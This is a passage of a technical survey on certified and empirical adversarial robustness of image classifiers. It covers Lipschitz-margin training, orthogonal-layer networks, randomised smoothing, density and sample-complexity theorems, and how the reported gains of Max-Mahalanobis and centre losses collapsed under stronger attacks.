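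Most of the difficulty lies in λ, which depends on the network as much as the margin does. If the network multiplies all its features by ten, the margin and λ both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. The Lipschitz constant K gives the upper bound λ ≤ Kε. For centres 14.9 apart and an ε of 1.74, the condition again holds whenever K is below 4.3. Without a bound on K, running attacks and recording how far the features move gives only a lower bound on λ, because a better attack might move them further.

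Mustafa and colleagues' prototype conformity loss contains no term that limits λ. For each picture, the loss starts with the distance from the features to their own class centre. It subtracts the average, over the other classes, of the distance from the features to that class's centre plus the distance between the two centres. If a picture lies exactly at its own centre and all centres are 6 apart, the loss is −12. Multiplying all features and centres by ten lowers it to −120 without changing the adversarial risk. Training adds softmax cross-entropy to this loss, but for pictures the network classifies correctly, that term also falls when the features grow and the final weights stay the same. A falling loss therefore does not establish that the margin has grown faster than 2λ.

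### Putting the Lipschitz constant into the loss

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can be calculated from its layers. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a Lipschitz constant equal to the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The usual nonlinear functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. For layers in sequence, multiplying their constants gives the upper bound for the whole network.

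This product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together the layers leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard for general networks, so no known method is efficient in every case.

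Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the network so that the product became a useful bound. Before calculating softmax cross-entropy, their method adds √2 K_F r to every score except that of the correct class, where r is the radius they want to guarantee. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original lead was large enough to guarantee r.

Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first class is correct, and the target radius r is 0.5. If K_F is 1, the method adds 0.71 to the other two scores, and the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.32. If K_F is 4, it adds 2.83, and the loss rises to 1.42. Training can lower the loss by increasing the lead or by reducing K_F. If a picture falls short of the target radius, multiplying all scores by ten does not help, because the added amount also grows tenfold. The target radius cannot be arbitrarily large, because for very large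 r the best solution is a constant function, which gives every picture the same scores.

They tested the method on a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the calculated bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest stretch found by searching. The median guaranteed radius for the test images was at most 0.012, although the DeepFool attack needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the network. After Lipschitz-margin training, the bound was 1.42 times the largest stretch found, and the median guaranteed radius rose to 1.02, which is more than the median change DeepFool needed to fool the ordinarily trained network.

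The results for a larger network were weaker. On SVHN, a 16-layer network trained this way had a guaranteed radius above 0.029 for just over half of the test pictures. It labelled 96.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 98.3% for the ordinary network. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small successful change, its accuracy was 55.1% at an ℓ2 size of 0.5, compared with 21.0% for the ordinary network. These attack results are optimistic because Tsuzuku and colleagues used 100 steps and no random restarts. A variant with modified layers and a target radius of 0.1 had a median guaranteed radius above 0.08, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 86%.

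Two earlier methods that limited only the weight matrices barely improved on the ordinary network in the same test. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this partly to batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales the features during training. It can undo a limit on the weights by enlarging the features afterwards. Their own method includes these layers when calculating the constant.

### Networks with a constant of 1

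Most later work fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius for a picture is the gap between its two highest scores divided by √2. Computing it takes one pass through the network. The share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and certifies at a given radius is its certified accuracy. This estimates one minus the adversarial risk from below, whereas robust accuracy under an attack estimates it from above.

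Orthogonal matrices suit such networks because they preserve the length of every vector. A layer that shrinks some directions would also satisfy the limit, but it would reduce the differences between scores and make the certificates smaller. Parseval networks penalize departures from orthogonality, which brings the constant close to 1 without guaranteeing it. Other networks compute each matrix with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result.

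Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and training can choose V freely. The resulting matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the length stays the same. Their network is called BRONet.

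Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead adjust the orthogonal matrices directly, using training steps that keep them almost exactly orthogonal and correcting them after each pass through the data. Their network combines information from neighbouring parts of a picture by shifting some of its features by one position, which also preserves length. This reduced the computation needed for training enough to make networks with one to two billion weights practical, while most earlier certified networks had fewer than 100 million.

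The table gives the certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes. Cayley and AOL are earlier networks named after their layer types.

| Network | Generated training pictures | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cayley (2021) | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
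| LipNeXt, 256 million weights (2026) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights (2026) | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights (2026) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Even the largest radius, 108/255 or 0.42, is below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount, this radius covers a change of only about two brightness steps, while the usual ℓ∞ budget allows eight. These figures are not comparable with the 75% robust accuracy on Bunzel's leaderboard, which was measured with attacks at the larger ℓ∞ budget and is not guaranteed.

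Networks with the guarantee are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The best LipNeXt classifier labels 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's list. Among the networks trained without generated pictures, AOL certified the most pictures at 108/255 but had the lowest accuracy on unaltered ones.

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained the same design for a radius of 1, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 41.0%, and certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%. The previous network they compared it with reached 18.8% and 14.2% on the same two measures.

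### Allocating a limited margin

With the constant fixed, a network cannot increase every margin by stretching its features. If it certifies a radius of 0.3 around a frog picture and 0.2 around a cat picture, the two pictures must be at least 0.5 apart, since no point can have both labels. A larger certified region around one picture can therefore leave less room for a region around another.

Lai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. They prove that low complexity sets a lower bound on the average margin loss, and that a small Lipschitz constant keeps the complexity low. Their upper bound on the complexity is the Lipschitz constant times the average length of an image's pixel vector, divided by the required margin. This is too loose to give a useful lower bound on the loss for real photographs.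 For CIFAR-10 it is far above 1, while the loss never exceeds 1.

Their practical proposal is to stop rewarding margins that are already large. An earlier method had subtracted a multiple of the margin from the loss for every correctly labelled picture, however large the margin was. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all scores by a temperature T. The offset demands a minimum lead, as in Lipschitz-margin training. The factor (1 − p)^β approaches zero once a picture has a comfortable lead, so training concentrates on the others.

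On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier method and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied less with logit annealing than with the earlier method. On ImageNet, logit annealing alone raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%, but for the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, accuracy at that radius fell from 43.0% to 42.5%.

Other certified networks build the required lead into the loss differently. GloRo adds a "not certified" class. Its score is the runner-up's plus √2 K_F ε, so the network predicts it whenever the top score's lead is too small for a certificate. EMMA, the loss that Hu and colleagues use, adapts the required lead to each image's closest competing classes.

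Extra training images have had a larger effect than these changes to the loss. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Without the generated images, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy from 45.9% to 43.3%, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a finding from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

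### Other certificates and their weak points

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without special layers. It adds Gaussian noise of spread σ to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each and takes the most common label. Brau and colleagues explain that this too limits a Lipschitz constant. If p is the probability that the classifier chooses a given class under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The certified radius is

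(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common classes. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, it is 0.64. The classifier has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the certificate can be wrong, though usually in fewer than 0.1% of cases. According to Hu and colleagues, it also takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each picture.

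Certificates from a Lipschitz constant are exact in theory, but errors in the program that calculates them can make them invalid. Power iteration, a common method for estimating a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early underestimates the constant and gives a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in GloRo's published code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST's test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. They add that, because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, whether its constant is valid depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole training process.

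These methods are also hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A standard attention layer, which lets each part of the input use information from the others, multiplies functions of the input and has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Researchers have designed attention layers with a finite constant, for example by replacing the product with a squared distance. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

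## Proofs about density and its conflict with separation

Moving classes apart is only half of what the losses try to do. In their paper on softmax cross-entropy, Pang and colleagues also wanted to pack the features of each class closely together. They define the sample density near a feature vector z as

SD(z) = ΔN / Vol(ΔB),

where ΔB is a small region around z, Vol(ΔB) is its volume, and ΔN is the number of training pictures whose features fall inside it. They expected a dense region to hold enough training examples for the network to give reliable answers there, even under attack.

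### The shortage of training data

The argument starts from a proof in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. They studied two Gaussian classes in d dimensions with centres θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries typically have magnitude about 1, and the noise σ in each entry can be as large as a constant times d^¼. At that noise level, a single entry gives little information about the class when d is large, but all d entries together identify it.

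One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier takes the dot product of a new input with that example and assigns the input to the example's class if the result is positive. With high probability, its error rate is at most 1%.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can exploit the noise in that one example. The signal contributes about d to the dot product. Shifting every entry by ε in the worst direction changes the product by roughly εσd, which exceeds the signal once ε is larger than 1/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, which reduces the attacker's effect to about εσd/√n. Robustness therefore requires about ε²σ² examples, ignoring constants. When σ is near its limit, this becomes ε²√d, so inputs with four times as many entries need about twice as many examples.

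Schmidt and colleagues proved that this number of examples suffices and that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected adversarial risk is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In the proof, the learner's best estimate of the first class's centre after n examples is a vector v, and its estimate for the other class is −v. When n is small, every entry of v is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract v from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second, which leaves the learner with no information to tell them apart.

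Experiments with photographs gave similar results. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, accuracy on unaltered pictures levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy under PGD did. Pang and colleagues considered new pictures costly, so they decided to rearrange the features of the pictures they already had.

### How softmax cross-entropy lets features spread

With two classes, if the correct score leads the other by g, the softmax cross-entropy loss is

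L = log(1 + e^(−g)).

If the constants b are zero, doubling every feature doubles the lead. Increasing the lead from 4 to 8 cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003, a factor of about 54, without changing any label. With 64 features, doubling them also multiplies the volume a class occupies by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, and divides its density by the same number.

Training can get the same reduction in loss by doubling the weights W, without moving the features. Softmax cross-entropy therefore allows the features to spread but doesn't require it. The incentive also fades quickly, since raising the lead from 8 to 16 lowers the loss by only another 0.0003. Pang and colleagues add that, in practice, batch normalisation keeps the features from drifting to infinity.

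Enlarging all the features increases the distance between classes and the spread within them by the same factor. According to Das and Chaudhuri (2019) in *On the Separability of Classes with the Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, a falling loss can even improve separation relative to spread. They measure the distance between two feature vectors by multiplying their difference by a matrix of weight differences and taking the length of the result.

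Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 90% for one frog picture, 99% for a second frog picture, and 99% for a cat picture. It splits the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes. By this measure, the two frogs are 7.2 apart, and the first frog is 16.7 from the cat. If training divides the probability of error by ten for all three pictures, the distance between the frogs stays near 7, while the distance from the first frog to the cat grows to 24.9.

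Das and Chaudhuri derive a lower bound on the probability that the between-class distance is the larger one. The bound is unreliable because one step in its derivation would imply that the first frog is at least 27 from the cat. They also treat the weight differences as independent Gaussian numbers to convert their measure into ordinary distance. But the example supports their main point and weakens the case that softmax cross-entropy necessarily produces poorly separated features.

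### The two density theorems

To calculate density, Pang and colleagues take ΔB to be the shell between two surfaces of equal loss, C and C + ΔC. Their Theorem 1 covers losses in which the score of class i is

hᵢ = −aᵢ‖z − μᵢ‖² + Bᵢ,

where μᵢ is the class centre, Bᵢ a constant and aᵢ a scale that sets how quickly the score falls away from the centre. They simplify the loss by keeping only the correct class k and its strongest competitor j. If those two classes have different scales, the surfaces of equal loss are spheres, and the density is

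SD(z) ∝ N_kj · p_kj(C) / r^(d−1).

Here d is the number of features, r is the radius of the sphere, N_kj is the number of training images of class k whose strongest competing class is j, and p_kj(C) describes how common a loss of C is among those images.

A case with one feature shows what goes wrong. Let the frogs have their centre at 0 and a scale of 1, and the cats a centre at 3 and a scale of 2, with both constants zero. For a frog, the lead over the cat score is

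−z² + 2(z − 3)² = (z − 6)² − 18.

The lead depends only on the distance from the point 6. It is 18 at the frogs' centre and 63 at −3, so moving a frog past its centre and away from the other frogs can lower its loss. With more features, the points of equal loss form a sphere around 6 with radius r, where r² is 18 plus the lead. Raising the lead from 4 to 8 raises r² from 22 to 26. In 64 dimensions this makes r^(d−1) about 190 times as large, and the density falls by that factor if the other terms stay the same. The cats' lead peaks at 18, so their loss can never reach zero, and the peak is at 6 instead of at their centre.

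This theorem does not cover ordinary softmax cross-entropy, because all its classes have the same scale. Its surfaces of equal loss are parallel hyperplanes, and the region between two of them is unbounded, so the loss does not directly control density. The theorem applies to variants such as the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss of Wan and colleagues, which learns a separate scale for each class.

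Pang and colleagues also object that N_kj is small. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class but only about 500 for each pair of class and competitor. The small number is partly a result of how the pictures are grouped, since two frog pictures with different strongest competitors can still be neighbours in the feature space.

Theorem 2 covers the loss they propose instead, which is half the squared distance to a centre that stays fixed during training:

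L = ½‖z − μ_y‖².

A loss of C now corresponds to a sphere of radius √(2C) around the centre, and the density is

SD(z) ∝ N_k · p_k(C) / C^((d−1)/2).

All N_k images in the class count toward the density, and the denominator of the density shrinks as features approach the class centre. Halving the distance to the centre cuts the loss to a quarter and, with 64 features, divides the denominator by 2^63.

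Both proofs treat the shell's thickness as ΔC, although a change of ΔC in the loss moves the radius by ΔC/√(2C). The exponent in Theorem 2 should therefore be (d − 2)/2, a minor correction when d is 64. The term p_k(C) matters more, because the theorem does not specify it. Suppose the features of a class form a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 64 dimensions. Their typical distance from the centre is 8, so very few lie near it, and p_k(C) is proportional to C³¹e^(−C). Dividing by the exact denominator, which is proportional to C³¹, gives a density proportional to e^(−C), which stays finite as the loss approaches zero at the centre.

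A low loss for one image therefore does not imply that the features around it are dense. Density does rise when training shrinks the whole cloud of features, and halving the cloud's width multiplies the density by 2^64. A shell also represents a neighbourhood poorly, because two features on the same shell may lie on opposite sides of the centre.

### Collapse and the choice of scale

An earlier method, the centre loss of Wen and colleagues, uses the same squared distance but learns the centres. During training, each centre follows the average of its class's features. If the network halves all its features, the centres move halfway to zero, and the loss falls to a quarter. The network can reach the lowest possible loss, zero, by mapping every picture to the same point. Each class is then infinitely dense, but the features contain no information about the label.

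Wen and colleagues therefore add softmax cross-entropy, which pushes the classes apart again. The two terms conflict, and a weight λ sets the balance between them. Fixed centres avoid the collapse without a second term. For example, if every centre has length 10, a feature vector at zero has a loss of 50.

Density also depends on the units of the feature space. With 64 features, a tenfold enlargement like that of layout C divides the density by 10^64 without changing the adversarial risk. A sensible target is therefore the distance between classes relative to the spread within them. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, which Das and Chaudhuri contrast with cross-entropy, maximises a ratio of this kind. For two classes along one line it is

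J = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the class means and s₁² and s₂² their variances. Along the line between the two centres, J is 36 for layouts A and C and 5.8 for layout B. Shrinking or enlarging everything leaves J unchanged, so neither collapse nor uniform spreading can improve it. It still leaves out how far an attack can move the features.

### Whether packed features can replace data

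Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on sample complexity does not show that denser features can replace more training data. The bound counts training inputs and holds for every learning algorithm, including one that trains a network with a density loss. Packing the features together raises ΔN/Vol(ΔB) without adding any images. A large enough network could map all its training images of frogs to a single point, where the density would be infinite whether there were ten images or 5,000. A new or attacked image of a frog could still map to a different point.

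A second example from Schmidt and colleagues shows that changing the representation can reduce the data needed. Each entry of an input is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But if the classifier first replaces every entry below zero with −1 and every other entry with +1, it undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for both accuracy and robustness.

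This thresholding step reduces the region that an attack can reach to a single point. It does not pack the classes more tightly, because unaltered inputs stay exactly where they were. It relies on knowing in advance that the inputs take only two values. On MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples a robust network needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

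A density loss could still help with photographs, which need not behave like the Gaussian example. It might lead training to a more robust network among the many that fit the same pictures. The sample-complexity theorem is no reason to expect this benefit, which would have to come from how the network handles altered pictures.

Extra pictures can address the shortage, even without labels. Xiong and colleagues describe two papers, by Carmon and colleagues and by Uesato and colleagues, in which one classifier labels new pictures and a second trains on them. Both groups prove that enough unlabelled examples can close the gap in the Gaussian setting, although this takes more examples than it would with labelled ones.

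### Density of the pictures themselves

Other proofs connect robustness with density in the input space, where no training loss can change it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs with entries between 0 and 1, which fill a cube of volume 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, so that U = 1 for a class spread evenly over all of it. If the classifier assigns that class at most half the cube, a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with a probability of at least

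1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the published theorem, where the exponent is twice as large as it should be.

The proof uses a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional cube, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the cube. The regions with other labels together fill at least half, so the points further than ε from them occupy very little volume. Much of a class's probability can lie in that volume only if the class is very dense there.

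For an evenly spread class and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the bound is 85%, but it drops to zero once U reaches about 7. Real photographs are far denser than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the theorem does not show that attacks on them are inevitable.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that density is necessary. If some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ, at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of input entries. This is because points safe from attack must lie at least ε inside the region with their label, and in high dimensions this inner part is a tiny fraction of the region. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than a ten-trillionth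 of its volume.

In the input space, density follows from robust separation but gives no protection on its own, since two classes could be packed into the same small set. Pal and colleagues' second theorem therefore adds a separation condition. It assumes that each class has a set containing all but a share δ of it, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a risk of at most δ + γ then exists. The construction uses the gaps between the sets and does not need the sets to be small.

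Shafahi and colleagues looked for an effect of density in real data. They enlarged MNIST's digits to 56 by 56 pixels by copying each pixel, so that each image had 3,136 entries, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were still much easier to attack than those trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the lower density of CIFAR-10's classes. However, photographs differ from digits in many other ways, and nobody can measure U for either.

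Shafahi and colleagues also proved that enlarging pictures by copying pixels has no effect on the best achievable robustness if the attack budget grows with the picture. Doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 distance between any two pictures, and the density rises just enough to compensate. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to attack as the digits grew, which they attribute to training.

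Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used real photographs to test how resolution affects the volume of each class. They estimated the volume by fitting a box around the class's pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary, and wrote the volume as e^(−λn). For vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The classes therefore shrink extremely fast as resolution increases, and Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information about them. The estimate needed at least 30,000 pictures per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each of the 300 originals, and the exact figures depend on those copies.

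Yet the networks became easier to attack at higher resolutions. Using a set of food photographs, the researchers measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. That change fell from 0.000316 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.000057 at 400 by 400. The total change needed, measured in ℓ2 distance, rose from about 2.0 to about 5.2, but it would have risen to about 12 if robustness had kept pace with the size of the pictures, as it can when pixels are simply copied.

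Most of the measured density was common to all the classes. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ was 2.31 for the whole set of seed photographs and 2.91 for an average class. Photographs of every kind occupy a tiny part of the input space, but that alone does not separate the classes.

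## Experiments with class centres fixed in advance

In 2018 and 2019, Pang and colleagues proposed two losses that keep the class centres at the corners of a simplex throughout training. They reported large gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but nearly all of these gains disappeared under stronger attacks. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a network trained with the second loss, its robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fell from the reported 31.4% to 0.00%. The original experiments are still useful because they varied separation and density independently, and the published numbers already gave some reason to doubt the gains.

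### The Max-Mahalanobis network

An ordinary classifier learns the weights W of its final layer together with the features. For the 2018 Max-Mahalanobis network, Pang and colleagues computed the class centres before training and kept them fixed.

Their algorithm puts the first centre at (1, 0, 0, …). For each later centre, it sets the coordinates one by one so that the dot product with every earlier centre is −1/(c − 1), where c is the number of classes. It then chooses one more coordinate to bring the length to 1. With four classes, the required dot product is −1/3, and the centres are

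(1, 0, 0), (−0.33, 0.94, 0), (−0.33, −0.47, 0.82) and (−0.33, −0.47, −0.82).

The last step is to multiply every centre by the chosen length s. The classes can be assigned to the corners in any order, because all pairs of corners are equally far apart.

The loss treats each class as a round Gaussian cloud with a spread of 1 around its centre. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class k as

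p(k) = exp(−½‖z − μₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−½‖z − μⱼ‖²),

and the loss is −log p(y) for the correct class y. Since all centres have the same length, the squared lengths cancel, and p(k) depends only on the dot products z·μₖ. The result is softmax cross-entropy with the rows of W frozen at the centres and the constants b set to zero.

Freezing W fixes the directions of the decision boundaries but does little to gather the features around the centres. With ten classes and s = 10, the correct class has a lead of 111 over every other class when a picture's features lie exactly at their centre. When the features lie only a tenth of the way from the origin to the centre, the lead is 11.1 and the loss is about 0.00013, so training does little to move them further. However, the theorem that favours the simplex arrangement assumes that the features form Gaussian clouds around the centres.

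Pang and colleagues' appendix starts from a fuller objective with a second term, −log P(z), where P(z) is the density of all ten clouds together at the point z. They dropped this term by assuming that the features already followed the intended distribution. With the term included, the objective becomes

−log p(y) − log P(z) = ½‖z − μ_y‖² + constant,

which is the loss they proposed a year later.

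The squared length s² is the only new setting. At s² = 1, two centres would be 1.5 apart, and 23% of each cloud would lie on the wrong side of the boundary between them. Very large values lead to overfitting. Pang and colleagues chose the value by five-fold cross-validation on unaltered pictures, training on four fifths of the training pictures, measuring the error on the remaining fifth and repeating this for each fifth. A value of 100 gave the lowest average error on CIFAR-10.

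They then trained a ResNet-32, a standard 32-layer network, with each loss. On unaltered test pictures, the Max-Mahalanobis version had an error rate of 8.04%, compared with 7.13% for softmax cross-entropy. The table shows accuracy under three attacks. Pixel values span a range of 1, so ε = 0.04 allows changes of about ten brightness steps out of 255.

| Attack | Softmax, ε = 0.04 | Max-Mahalanobis, ε = 0.04 | Max-Mahalanobis, ε = 0.20 |
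| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step, towards any wrong label | 20.0% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| Basic iterative attack, towards any wrong label | 5.5% | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| Iterative attack towards the least likely label | 0.2% | 70.0% | 31.2% |

The last two rows are inconsistent, because the targeted attack succeeded far more often than the untargeted one, even though forcing one particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label. Every picture misclassified under the targeted attack also counts as an error under an untargeted one. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 was therefore at most 70.0%, and the 91.2% figure was at least 21 points too high.

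A likely cause is that the loss is flat. The basic iterative attack follows the gradient of −log p(y), which is proportional to 1 − p(y). At a lead of 111, this factor is below 10⁻⁴⁷, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. The least-likely-class attack uses the loss for a label whose probability is close to zero, so its gradient stays large.

The column for ε = 0.20 gives another reason for caution. At this budget, an attacker can shift every value by up to 51 brightness steps, enough to turn much of a photograph grey, yet accuracy under the basic iterative attack barely changed.

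The Carlini–Wagner attack, with up to 10,000 steps for each setting of its internal constant, fooled both networks on nearly every picture. The average root-mean-square change it needed was 0.67 brightness steps per pixel value for softmax cross-entropy and 2.80 for the Max-Mahalanobis network, or ℓ2 lengths of about 0.15 and 0.61. The basic iterative attack could make changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 2.2 and still failed on nine pictures out of ten. Together, these results make the 91.2% hard to believe, though they do not strictly contradict each other, because a Carlini–Wagner change may exceed 0.04 in a few pixel values.

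Pang and colleagues also compared their network with adversarially trained ones, which scored only 7.0% and 5.3% under the basic iterative attack at ε = 0.04. Mądry and colleagues had already reached 46% on CIFAR-10 at a slightly smaller ε. Pang and colleagues made adversarial examples using a finished network, then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of these and unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues attacked the network as it changed during training, which probably explains much of the difference.

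Pang and colleagues also compared accuracy without attacks on 20 versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, and the Max-Mahalanobis network was more accurate than the ordinary one on almost all of them. Recent work still uses the simplex arrangement for classes of unequal size, though no longer as a defence on its own. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty to adversarial training that pushes the classifier's weight vectors towards equal lengths and equal angles between them, to keep common classes from shrinking the margins of rare ones.

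### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The second loss of Pang and colleagues is the squared-distance loss from their density theorem, ½‖z − μ*_y‖², where μ*_y is the simplex centre of the correct class. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. They again used centres of length 10, which stay 14.9 apart throughout training. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by moving features towards their centres, which makes each class denser.

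For features a tenth of the way from the origin to their centre, the 2018 loss was about 0.00013, while the centre loss is 40.5. The centre loss also pulls each picture's features towards their class centre in proportion to their distance from it.

The length of the centres matters less than it did in 2018. As with layout C, dividing the centres and the features by ten does not change any label and divides the loss on every picture by 100. Fixing a large separation in this loss therefore only sets the unit of length, apart from side effects of other training settings.

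Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They attacked it with PGD, using steps of 2/255 and several random starts, and found that 100 or 200 steps were no more effective than 50. When testing the centre loss, they replaced the attack's usual cross-entropy objective with one that pushed the features away from their own class centre (untargeted) or towards the centre of a chosen wrong class (targeted). The table gives their results for perturbations of up to 8/255.

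| Training loss | Unaltered | 50-step untargeted PGD | 50-step targeted PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | at most 1% |
| Max-Mahalanobis network (2018 loss) | 92.4% | 9.7% | at most 1% |
| Centre loss, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Centre loss, simplex centres | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |

The second row is in effect a retraction of the 2018 result. The same group tested the same loss against 50 steps of PGD with a budget slightly below 0.04 and measured 9.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% under the basic iterative attack.

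The random-centre variant places each centre at a random point on a sphere of radius 10 and otherwise trains in the same way. Random centres provide 14.8 points of the reported 21.2-point gain over softmax cross-entropy, about 70%, and the simplex arrangement adds the other 6.4. Pang and colleagues took this as evidence that density alone improves robustness considerably.

The 2018 loss allows a second estimate because it has simplex centres but no strong pull towards them. Replacing softmax cross-entropy with the 2018 loss adds 6.1 points, and replacing the 2018 loss with the centre loss adds another 15.1. In both estimates, about 6 points come from the arrangement of the centres and about 15 from the switch to squared distance.

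Random centres are also well separated, which makes this division less clear. In a space with 64 dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles. Ten random centres of length 10 would lie about 14 apart on average, with the closest pair around 12 apart, compared with 14.9 for the simplex. The experiment therefore compares good separation with slightly better separation and cannot show what density would achieve without separation. The switch from softmax cross-entropy also changes the shape of the loss, which affects how easily an attack can find adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reduced the accuracy of the centre-loss model to under 0.5% at almost the same budget, so most of the 21 points came from the difficulty of the search and not from a lower adversarial risk.

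The untargeted attack had a weak objective. Suppose a frog picture's features start at the frog class centre. Moving them 10 units directly away from all other centres raises the loss to 50 but leaves the label unchanged. Moving them 7.45 units towards the cat centre reaches the decision boundary but raises the loss only to 27.8. An attack that maximises this loss can therefore push the features outward instead of towards the boundary.

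Pang and colleagues tested for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients. It uses the network's outputs on many slightly altered copies of a picture to estimate the best direction in which to change it. With 128 copies per estimate, accuracy under ten steps of the untargeted attack was 57.0%. It fell to 41.0% with 4,096 copies and 37.0% with 8,192, close to the 36.0% under ten steps of PGD. They concluded that the gradients were reliable and the robustness real. But SPSA used the same objective as PGD, so the agreement is evidence that the gradients of that objective were reliable, not that the objective leads to errors.

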